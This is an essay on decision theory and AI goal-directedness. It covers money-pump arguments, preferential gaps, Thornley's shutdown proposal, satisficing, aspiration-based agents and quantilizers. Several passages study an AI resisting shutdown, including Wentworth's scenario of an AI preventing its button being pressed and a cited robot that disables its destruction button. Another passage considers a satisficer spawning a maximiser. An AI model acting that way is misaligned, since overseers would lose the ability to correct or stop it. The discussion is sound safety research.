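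In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces this argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who both write about the dangers of advanced AI. The argument is that agents that violate the axioms are open to sure losses, and capable agents will avoid sure losses, so capable agents will act as expected utility maximisers. Bales reads the conclusion as a claim about behaviour, which means that what capable agents do can be described as maximising expected utility.

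### Circular preferences

Suppose a shopper prefers an apple to a banana, a cherry to an apple and a banana to a cherry, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with a banana and three pounds. A trader who offers her the three swaps in turn earns three pence a round, so after a hundred rounds she has spent all her money and has a banana again.

A little foresight protects her from this trader. Suppose she knows that there will be only three offers and that a refusal ends the series. She can see that she would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her with a banana and three pence poorer. She would rather keep the apple from the first swap, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with an apple for a penny.

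She can still be exploited if the offers are arranged differently. Suppose the first of three stalls sells apples for a penny. If she walks on, the second offers a free banana, and if she walks on again, the third offers a free apple or a free cherry. She knows that she would take the cherry at the third stall. She doesn't want to swap a banana for a cherry, so she would take the banana at the second. Her choice at the first stall is therefore between an apple for a penny and a free banana, and she buys the apple. She pays a penny for an apple that she could have had free at the third stall, even though she knew about every offer from the start.

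She could decide beforehand to walk to the third stall and take the free apple. But once there she would prefer the cherry, so keeping to the plan would mean acting against her preference. This is a fairly strong case against circular preferences, provided that we describe the outcomes only as fruit and money. Shah's construction would also allow her to care about the route.

### Preferential gaps

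Completeness is harder to defend. An agent violates it by having a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference between two options that persists when one is slightly improved. Indifference doesn't persist in this way. Someone indifferent between two ten-pound notes will prefer either one if a penny is added to it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example in his comments on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). An agent cares about love and money but has no exact rate of exchange between them. It gives one of them a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, without settling which gets the larger weight, and it prefers one career to another only if that career does better both ways. With the careers labelled for the pump that follows, the scores are:

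| Career | Love | Money | Total if money weighs more | Total if love weighs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountant, higher salary | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A-minus: accountant, lower salary | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B: musician | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The agent prefers A to A-minus because A's total is higher in both columns. It has no preference between B and either of the accountant's jobs, because which job ranks higher depends on the weights.

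Suppose the agent holds A. Someone offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. Then someone offers to swap B for A-minus, and the agent may accept again, ending up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

The shopper could avoid her loss only by acting against one of her preferences, whereas this agent can avoid a loss without doing so. Thornley proposes that the agent never settle on an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it therefore refuses A-minus and remains a musician. By its own standards it loses nothing, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

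Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them. Under these assumptions, the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down A and then had to choose between X and Y. The rule excluded X because it was worse than A, but Y was worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, and would have kept A. If it didn't know about the later trades, its loss would come from a lack of information rather than a fault in its preferences.

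The rule requires the agent to have a memory, because whether it will swap B for A-minus depends on whether it once had the chance of A, and not only on the options in front of it. Some function of the agent's whole history will fit its behaviour, as some such function fits any behaviour. Thornley claims that no utility function over the careers themselves will fit.

### The dispute over the Complete Class Theorem

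Defenders of the exploitation argument often appeal to a result in statistics, the Complete Class Theorem. Suppose a farmer's harvest depends on whether the year is wet or dry. Policy 1 yields 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, policy 2 yields 7 in either, and policy 3 yields 2 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. None is *dominated*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in both kinds of year and better in one. Each also has the highest expected yield for some probabilities. Policy 2 is best if wet and dry years are equally likely, and policy 1 is best if four years in five are wet. The theorem is that, in general, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to the circumstances.

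Thornley objects that the theorem, which seems to link avoiding waste to maximising, assumes complete and transitive preferences. The proof needs a single number for each outcome, as in the farmer's case, but the agent with the two careers has no such number for each career.

Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can justify the theorem's assumptions. An agent with circular preferences will pay a penny for each swap around the circle. If an agent can't compare two goods, it has no reason to object to swapping them, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would refuse the swap that completes the pump. Thornley added that penny-a-swap pumps rule out only circular preferences, whereas transitivity also forbids preferring A to B and B to C while being unable to compare A and C.

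Yudkowsky then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids dominated choices but isn't a maximiser. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas his agent definitely prefers A to A-minus. Another participant thought that an agent with one gap would hardly differ from a maximiser. Thornley agreed but pointed out that an agent may have many gaps and behave quite differently. He seems to have the stronger argument about what the theorem proves, but the theorem doesn't settle whether the most capable agents will have many gaps.

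### Gustafsson's defence of the axioms

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest recent defence of the axioms, argues that rationality requires each of them. His case for completeness includes the pump that ends in A-minus. His arguments for the other three axioms assume that preferences are complete, so they lose a premise if the case for completeness fails. The example of the three stalls still works in that case, because it uses only the shopper's strict preferences.

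In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) denies that rationality requires completeness or even transitivity. He thinks it is enough that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. This condition rules out the shopper's preferences but allows the career-chooser's.

Even so, gaps in an agent's preferences raise difficult questions when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains an accountant's contract and which a musician's, and someone has added a small bonus to the left one. The left envelope offers the same chances as the right, plus the bonus, so it seems foolish not to prefer it. But however the coin fell, the envelopes hold different careers, and the agent has no preference between these even when one comes with the bonus. By that reasoning, it may take the right envelope.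 Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left. If they are correct, an agent with gaps has less freedom in choosing between gambles than between careers, though it may still be unable to rank the careers themselves.

### Bales's three premises

Bales divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them: that agents who violate any of the axioms can be exploited by a money pump, that advanced AI will not be vulnerable to money pumps, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it will do.

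The first fails at continuity, the axiom broken by the traveller who puts safety strictly first. This traveller will pay a penny to remove any risk from the fast journey, however small, whether it is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. That may be odd, but it is not a sure loss, since each penny buys a little safety. Bales calls it quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering would behave like the traveller, and might have good reason to.

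Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the money-pump argument for completeness. He suspects that it works if the aim is to predict how an AI will behave rather than to describe how it actually decides. He does not develop the point, and anyone defending it would have to explain why a system that can plan ahead would not follow something like Thornley's rule.

Bales disputes the second premise by observing that successful organisations can have circular preferences. On a board of three that decides by majority vote, Alice might rank three options Z, X, Y from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition.

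The protection may also have little value. A weakness does no harm until someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. People who take advantage of others usually rely on fraud, threats or better information, which perfect consistency does not guard against. An agent could put the effort of removing inconsistencies into understanding the stock market instead. Exact maximisation also takes an impractical amount of computing if the agent describes the world in fine detail.

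An inconsistent AI would not always want a consistent successor either. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the successor it designs prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, even though its maker prefers C. Bales concludes that development will probably push AI systems only partly towards consistency, mainly in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a real danger. This weaker claim relies on the system being a product of optimisation, shaped by what designers and competition reward.

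The third premise fails because, as Shah argued, any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales adds that restricting the utilities isn't enough if beliefs remain unrestricted. A man who digs up his garden every night may like holes, or he may like money and believe there is gold under the lawn. To predict what an AI will do, we need to know something about both its goals and its beliefs. Once we know that, the expected utility model may add little.

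### Whether agents would complete their own preferences

The dispute over preferential gaps also matters in practice. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will let people switch them off. An agent that prefers to keep running may resist shutdown, and one that prefers to stop may try to cause it. Exact indifference would prevent both, but the slightest change in the value of either outcome would turn it into a preference, while a preferential gap can survive such small changes.

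Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps in an agent's preferences would not last. In their example, John and David must agree on a pizza, and each can veto any change. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, while John's are 2, 3 and 1. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. No utility function fits this pattern. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

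John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would do better under a contract in which John sometimes allows the first swap and David sometimes allows the second, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 40 per cent of the time, and anchovy and pepperoni 30 per cent each. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they will get mushroom and anchovy 30 per cent of the time each, and pepperoni 40 per cent. David's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1. After signing, the pair will behave as if they had a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell infer that a single agent with gaps in its ranking also has an incentive to fill them.

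Thornley replies that the pair lose out only because they judge each trade separately. He proposes that an agent should reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by each of its utility functions and better by at least one. An agent that follows this rule and foresees both trades will go from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni without a contract. If it can't foresee them, it will never know what it missed, so the loss gives it no motive to change. A designer who can see further ahead might still complete the agent's preferences, but can also choose to leave them incomplete.

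Wentworth answers that an agent may plan ahead without knowing which trades it will meet. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. For example, an accountant on the lower salary might be able to become a musician, with a 10 per cent chance overall of ending up as an accountant on the higher salary. The gamble averages 9 for love and 1.1 for money. It scores 5.84 against 4 for staying put if love weighs more, and 4.26 against 6 if money weighs more. Neither option scores higher under both weightings, so the gap remains and the agent may stay where it is.

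One critic objected that staying put is still a mistake, because the gamble never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. Thornley showed that this standard ranks options in a circle. It ranks B above a gamble between a slightly worse B and a slightly better A, that gamble above A, A above a gamble between a slightly worse A and a slightly better B, and this last gamble above B. An agent that judged gambles this way would have preferences that money pumps can exploit.

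Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal defence of preference gaps. Under his rule, which builds on one of Bradley's, the agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not previously worse than another currently acceptable plan. He proves that an agent with consistent but incomplete preferences can then avoid both forced and merely permitted losses, even under uncertainty. The proofs cover agents that reconsider at every step and agents that reason backwards. For the first kind, the proof under uncertainty requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen gives no proof for agents that stick to their first plan, since by construction they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

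Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water, and next time it may. If the agent understands its situation from the start, he argues, it loses none of this freedom. If it meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices may rule some out, but he proves that they never rule out a whole group of options that the agent can rank against one another. For example, if careers in accounting form one such group and careers in music another, at least one career in each stays open, however many choices the agent faces.

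Wentworth thinks this removes the problem only by definition. In his view, it doesn't matter that an AI picked its plan arbitrarily if it then defends that plan as firmly as a maximiser would. The AI might settle on a future in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions to prevent this. Both agree that they would need to find out whether the gap would still be visible in what the agent spends resources on, but Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule interacts with Thornley's conditions.

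So an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid exploitation, though it needs some planning and memory to do so. This does not make such agents likely. A designer who doesn't care about gaps may find it simpler to build an agent that needs no special rule, and training may also favour the simpler agent.

### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace makes a more modest argument in a piece from AI Impacts, about what is likely rather than what is possible. She identifies three ways inconsistency could tend to disappear: agents may reform themselves, designers or selection may improve them, or consistent agents may outcompete the others.

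One of Grace's examples is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these aims differently from one deal to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea and will probably drive off once the argument is over.

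Her argument therefore depends on what happens inside an agent, which a maximising description leaves out. She expects an agent that resolves its conflicts will usually want roughly what it wanted before, but waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. It is unlikely to end up wanting only to twitch. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made people consistent, and the argument may not apply to something that has no preferences.

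Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replies in the discussion of the AI Impacts piece that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compares utility to health points in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Real people also die from enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. He thinks we likewise will not understand goals without studying concepts, instincts and desires. Another participant defends the comparison, arguing that a number predicting how much damage patients could survive would be very useful for deciding whom to treat first. Ngo accepts this but denies that the number would help anyone understand how a body works.

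Shah replied that Grace assumes the agent cares about something. He accepts her reasoning for agents that care about something reasonably simple, but he had meant to argue that an agent can be intelligent without caring about anything. In 2021 he thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, an early large language model, cared about things. Grace then distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of outcomes. She and Shah agreed that the pressure can turn weak goals into strong ones, though neither could say how far it reaches. They also agreed that it may have no effect on a system without any goals.

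## Decision rules that pursue a goal without maximising

An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no best option. Other agents could take the best option but follow a rule that doesn't require it. Economists and computer scientists have described several such rules precisely enough to program, so we can see what each one calculates. These rules mostly bear on whether pursuing a goal requires an internal optimiser.

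### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon set out the oldest of these rules in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it *satisficing* a year later. The agent sets an *aspiration level*, the lowest result it will accept. It looks at options one at a time, in whatever order they turn up, and takes the first that reaches the level. It lowers the level if no option reaches it for a while, and raises the level if good options are easy to find.

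One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. If he receives offers of 13,000, 14,500 and 15,200 dollars in turn, he refuses the first two and accepts the third. He doesn't consider whether a fourth buyer might pay 17,000, so he doesn't need to estimate what future buyers are likely to offer. A satisficer can also set separate acceptable levels for different needs, such as the rent of a flat and the journey to work, without deciding how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth.

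In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon imagined an animal that needs only food, sees a short way ahead and wanders at random until food comes into view. If, for example, one place in a thousand has food and each move brings a hundred new places into view, the chance of seeing no food after a move is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. If the animal can make 90 moves between meals, its chance of starving before the next one is 0.905^90, about one in 8,000. It feeds itself reliably without comparing any two paths. The rule works because food is plentiful enough; if food were ten times scarcer, the animal's chance of starving would be about 40 per cent.

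The house seller compares each offer with a minimum price and never with another offer, so he isn't an internal optimiser. As long as he keeps to the same minimum, his behaviour can still be described as maximising a function that gives 1 to any sale at 15,000 dollars or more and 0 to everything else.

Satisficing goes wrong when the level is out of reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study this with a row of slot machines that pay out either 1 or 0, each with its own unknown probability. Their agent gives every machine a value,

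value = share of past plays × (average payout − aspiration level)

and plays the machine with the highest value. Suppose the level is 0.6, machine A has had 80 of the first 100 plays and machine B has had 20. If both have paid 0.5 on average, A's value is 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and B's is −0.02, so the agent turns to B, which it knows less about. If A has paid 0.7 on average and B 0.9, the values are 0.08 and 0.06, and the agent stays with A even though B looks better. It explores while nothing is good enough and settles down once something is.

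Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines and set the level at 1, which a machine could meet only by paying out every time. The agent never settled on a machine, and its losses relative to always playing the best one grew at a steady rate. A version that lowered the level based on its results lost less. When they set the level halfway between the average payouts of the best and second-best machines, only the best machine could meet it, so satisficing amounted to maximising. However, they had to know the payouts in advance to set the level there.

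The formula also shows how a goal that an agent has not yet reached can influence its choices. Adding the aspiration level to every value leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the values into estimates of what each machine pays. Each estimate mixes the aspiration level with the machine's record, and the record counts for more when the machine has a larger share of the plays. Suppose the level is 0.6 and a machine has paid 0.2 on average over 50 of the first 100 plays, which gives an estimate of 0.4. If the agent then ignores that machine for 900 plays, the machine's share falls to a twentieth and its estimate rises to 0.58, close to the aspiration level, even though the agent has lost none of its data. Shinriki and colleagues suggest looking for the same drift in how animals revalue options they have given up.

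Unlike the house seller, this agent scores its options and picks the highest-scoring one. It satisfices on payouts while internally optimising a score of its own, so we can't tell what a system computes just from knowing that it satisfices.

### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that designs AI agents without an objective to maximise. The team also rejects satisficing. A satisficer still treats more of some measure as better and only stops before reaching the maximum, so it remains subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The team prefers to give an agent a range of acceptable outcomes. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's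 economic output.

The simplest task of this kind is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number, the *aspiration*. Say an agent has two options, worth 4 and 10, and an aspiration of 6. If it takes the second option with probability *p*, the expected value is

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

This equals 6 when *p* is one third. The agent therefore takes the option worth 10 one time in three and the option worth 4 otherwise. A maximiser would always take the 10, and so might a satisficer with a level of 6, because 4 is below that level.

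When a task has several steps, the agent has to update its aspiration after each one. For example, a robot might aim to collect 6 litres of rainwater on average. On a wet day it can collect anything from 8 to 14 litres, and on a dry day anything from 0 to 6. If the two kinds of day are equally likely, its expected total can be anywhere from 4 to 10 litres, and 6 is a third of the way up that range. Once the robot sees the weather, it aims a third of the way up the new range, which means 10 litres on a wet day and 2 on a dry one, for an average of 6. It can update its aspiration in the same way after each later step.

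Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that a procedure like this succeeds for several quantities at once. One of their examples is an errand to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro apiece. With two quantities, each plan's expected results can be plotted as a point, and three plans form a triangle. An agent can reach any point inside it by choosing among the plans with suitable probabilities. With *d* quantities, it needs *d* + 1 plans. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, that the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the aspiration is achievable at the start.

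There are usually many policies that meet an aspiration but few that reach a maximum, so an agent with an aspiration has some freedom in how it acts. In Dima and colleagues' method, the agent can propose almost any action. The method then mixes in other actions that compensate for it, and gives the proposed action as much probability as the aspiration allows. The researchers suggest using this freedom to make the agent cautious. It could favour actions that resemble what people do, or that limit its ability to cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against pursuing any of these criteria as far as possible, since the agent would then be maximising again.

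A guarantee about averages can be of little use by itself. A heating system that keeps a room at 0 degrees half the time and 40 degrees the other half averages 20. Dima and colleagues recommend preferring actions that keep the spread small, but their proof covers only the expected totals, and it doesn't apply if the model of the world is wrong.

The design also contains more optimisation than its behaviour suggests. To place 6 a third of the way between 4 and 10, the agent must first find out that 4 and 10 are the limits. For a single quantity, Dima and colleagues use the policies that minimise and maximise it as reference plans. The agent computes the maximum but doesn't aim for it, so it doesn't act as an internal optimiser of the quantity in its task, even though one of its parts is an optimiser.

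Heitzig's more recent work accepts an objective but pursues it only partway. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, construct a measure of how able people are to reach whatever goals they might have. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes for certain has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. Their robot maximises the measure "softly", choosing each action with a probability proportional to

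2^(β × the long-term human power expected after the action)

The number β controls how hard the robot maximises. If one action is better than another by one bit, the robot takes it twice as often when β is 1 and about a thousand times as often when β is 10. Heitzig and Potham limit β because the measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and full maximisation might drive those to undesirable extremes.

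*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) predicts that its robot will ask for confirmation before it carries out orders. If people give a wrong order one time in ten, for instance, it asks once. It usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, since its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Softening the maximisation therefore doesn't remove every worrying tendency of maximisers. The paper tested the approach in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, and calls for tests in large environments with real people.

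### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that relies on ordinary behaviour for its safety. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would take in the same situation, each with its usual probability. The agent, which Taylor called a *quantilizer*, ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random in proportion to their probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions people might take.

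The point of the rule is a limit on harm, which follows in two steps. Let γ(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution. The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of *q*, so to make them add up to 1 it must divide each by *q*. It gives the others a probability of 0. For every action, then,

probability that the quantilizer takes *a* ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

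expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits the risk of disaster even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose that *q* is 0.01 and that people, acting as usual, would cause some disaster once in a million times. The quantilizer will cause it at most once in ten thousand times. Out of a million typical actions, it keeps the ten thousand that score highest and picks one at random, and in the worst case the disastrous action is among them. A maximiser will cause the disaster every time if the disastrous action scores highest. The summary of Taylor's paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

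The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer takes rare good actions. If a plan would cure a disease but people would try it only once in a billion times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will try it at most once in ten million. A smaller *q* makes finding the cure more likely but weakens the protection to the same degree. If ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, the bound may not protect against harm, since multiplying a considerable risk by a hundred allows near-certain harm.

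Taylor also shows that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that the factor in the bound multiplies when an agent quantilizes each choice separately. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual choices in a row, each of which people make one time in a thousand, so that they make both one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes each choice with *q* = 0.01 may make each one time in ten and both one time in a hundred. The disaster is then 10,000 times as likely as it is with people, rather than 100 times. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the original bound, but the number of plans grows very quickly with their length.

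MIRI reports that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs low in this sense. If an agent may take no action more than 1/q times as often as people do, it gets the highest expected utility by using the full allowance on the best actions until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A quantilizer can therefore be described fairly naturally as an agent that maximises expected utility under a cap on unusual behaviour. It also ranks actions by a score, and it differs from an internal optimiser only at the last step, where it draws from the top of the list instead of taking the first item.

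*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad survey of safety methods, expects satisficing and quantilizing to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they limit an agent's planning everywhere, not only where it is dangerous. It offers no measurements to support this. If it is right, developers who compete on performance will tend not to build satisficers or quantilizers. Such agents would then be rare among products of optimisation, but no less goal-directed.

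### Whether a satisficer would build a maximiser

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to satisficing as a safety measure. Suppose a program must earn at least 10,000 pounds. It could do this by writing a second program that earns as much money as possible. This plan easily meets the target, so a satisficing rule permits it, even though it creates a maximiser.

The objection doesn't show that a satisficer would prefer to build a maximiser. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so it will sell umbrellas if it considers that plan first. How likely it is to build a maximiser depends on the order in which it searches and on how demanding its threshold is. If it must be 99.9999 per cent certain of getting the 10,000 pounds, selling umbrellas won't be reliable enough, and the remaining plans may all be extreme.

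In defence of quantilizers, MIRI replies that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will seldom do it. If people do it once in a million times, the quantilizer will again do it at most once in ten thousand times. But this protection depends on what people actually do. Handing the job over would be an ordinary action for a quantilizer trained on a profession where people routinely run powerful optimising programs.

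An aspiration with an upper limit also helps, because a maximiser will tend to overshoot it. A target of "at least 10,000 pounds" allows any larger amount, while "between 10,000 and 11,000" does not. But the guarantee that Dima and colleagues prove concerns averages. In the example with options worth 4 and 10, the option worth 10 might be to start up a maximiser, and the agent would choose it one time in three. Their suggested criteria would count against such an action if it looked disruptive or unlike what people do, but the proof does not rule it out. Both rules make the agent less likely to start up a maximiser, but neither prevents it.

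### When stopping early is the best policy

A more fundamental objection is that satisficing may be maximisation after all, once we count the cost of searching. Imagine someone looking for a flat. Every flat has a score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and each viewing costs her two points' worth of time and trouble. If the best flat so far scores *z*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it is better by (100 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore

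(100 − z)² / 200

This is more than the cost of 2 as long as *z* is below 80. She does best to take the first flat that scores 80 or more, which is just what a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 would do. Other levels do worse:

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average score of the flat taken | Average score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
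| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A satisficer whose level is 80 therefore has a simple maximising description that includes every relevant cost. This doesn't mean she calculated the level; she may have taken it from a friend. To calculate it, she would have to know how scores are distributed and what a viewing costs her, whereas to follow Simon's rule she only has to judge whether a flat is good enough.

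A change in the cost of a viewing would distinguish the two cases. If the cost fell to half a point, the formula would put the best level at 90. Someone who calculates would raise her standard as soon as she learned of the change. A satisficer would keep hers at 80 until a run of easy successes led her to raise it, and even then she might not end up at 90.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the objection into a research programme in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They treat thinking as an activity with a price. Among all the procedures that a given brain could run, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

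expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of running the procedure

One of their applications is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard. Suppose people start from that number and correct it in small steps, each of which takes time. The early steps remove most of the error, so at some point a further correction is no longer worth the time. The best procedure stops there and leaves the estimate slightly too close to the starting number, so anchoring may be the result of using time sensibly.

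Such explanations need independent measurements of the resources that decisions use. If researchers can assume any amounts they like, they can make nearly any habit look like the best use of limited resources, just as they can find some function of the history to fit any behaviour.

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. The woman looking for a flat gains 5 points on average by raising her level from 60 to 80. If the effort of calculating this is equivalent to losing 6 points, she would do better to skip the calculation and stay at 60. But she can't know that the gain is 5 until she has done the calculation. She could first estimate whether it is likely to be worth the effort, but making the estimate takes effort too, and she might ask whether that is worthwhile. Every attempt to account for the effort of deciding creates another decision that also takes effort.

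A real agent must stop this regress somewhere, and it then follows a rule that it didn't choose by comparing rules. The rule could be a habit, an instinct or an aspiration level that has worked well so far. This is the best argument that goal-directed behaviour can't consist entirely of internal optimisation, and it applies to maximisers as well as satisficers. A chess program that searches for the best move still needs a rule for when to stop searching, usually a fixed limit on time or depth.

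The regress doesn't refute Lieder and Griffiths, because their account doesn't require the person to make the comparison. Evolution or years of practice may have selected a good procedure, and a scientist can work out afterwards how close it comes to the best one. The quality of Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs likewise comes from a designer. In both cases the optimising took place outside the agent, before the moment of choice. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly proposes judging AI agents' decisions by the information, time and resources the agents had at the time.

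Experiments are needed to test whether people's stopping points follow the time and effort of searching as closely as resource rationality predicts. If they do, human satisficing is probably a product of optimisation. It could still be satisficing in Simon's sense, as long as the person stops because the option is good enough and not because they calculated that further search wasn't worthwhile.

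## Models of purpose from control theory and biology

A satisficer considers options one by one, whereas a thermostat keeps a room warm without considering any. Engineers and biologists have based theories of purpose on devices like the thermostat. These theories bear mainly on whether a system that pursues a goal must be an internal optimiser, though control theorists have also worked out exactly when it is informative to describe a simple controller as maximising something.

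### Purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, even though its maker had one, because its hands move towards no final condition.

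Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purpose requires *negative feedback*. Signals from the goal show how far the object still is from it, and this margin of error controls what the object does next. A torpedo, for example, is steered by its present error. They hoped that explaining purpose through present error would free its study from the old idea of causes that come after their effects.

A thermostat reaches its goal and copes with disturbances without being an internal optimiser. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, and it switches the heater on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster, the heater stays on for longer and the temperature returns to 20. The thermostat only compares one reading with one fixed number. It does not list possible actions, forecast their results or score them.

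More sophisticated pursuit doesn't necessarily involve choosing between options either. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which follows the source it reacts to, with a cat, which runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict the mouse's path, but it could then work out a single meeting point and correct its course towards it.

Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. If a machine that chases a moving light turns too far, the feedback turns it back harder, and it overshoots by more on the other side, until eventually it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A good controller therefore has to resist its own motion as well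 as correct its error.

### When a controller minimises a cost

Control engineers usually start from a cost and look for the controller that minimises it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) reversed the problem by asking which criteria would make a given policy the best one. They found solutions in some simple cases. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman gave a general answer for an important class of controllers.

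Take a mass of one kilogram on a frictionless track. Let *x* be its distance from a target and *v* its velocity. A motor pushes it with the force

u = −k1·x − k2·v

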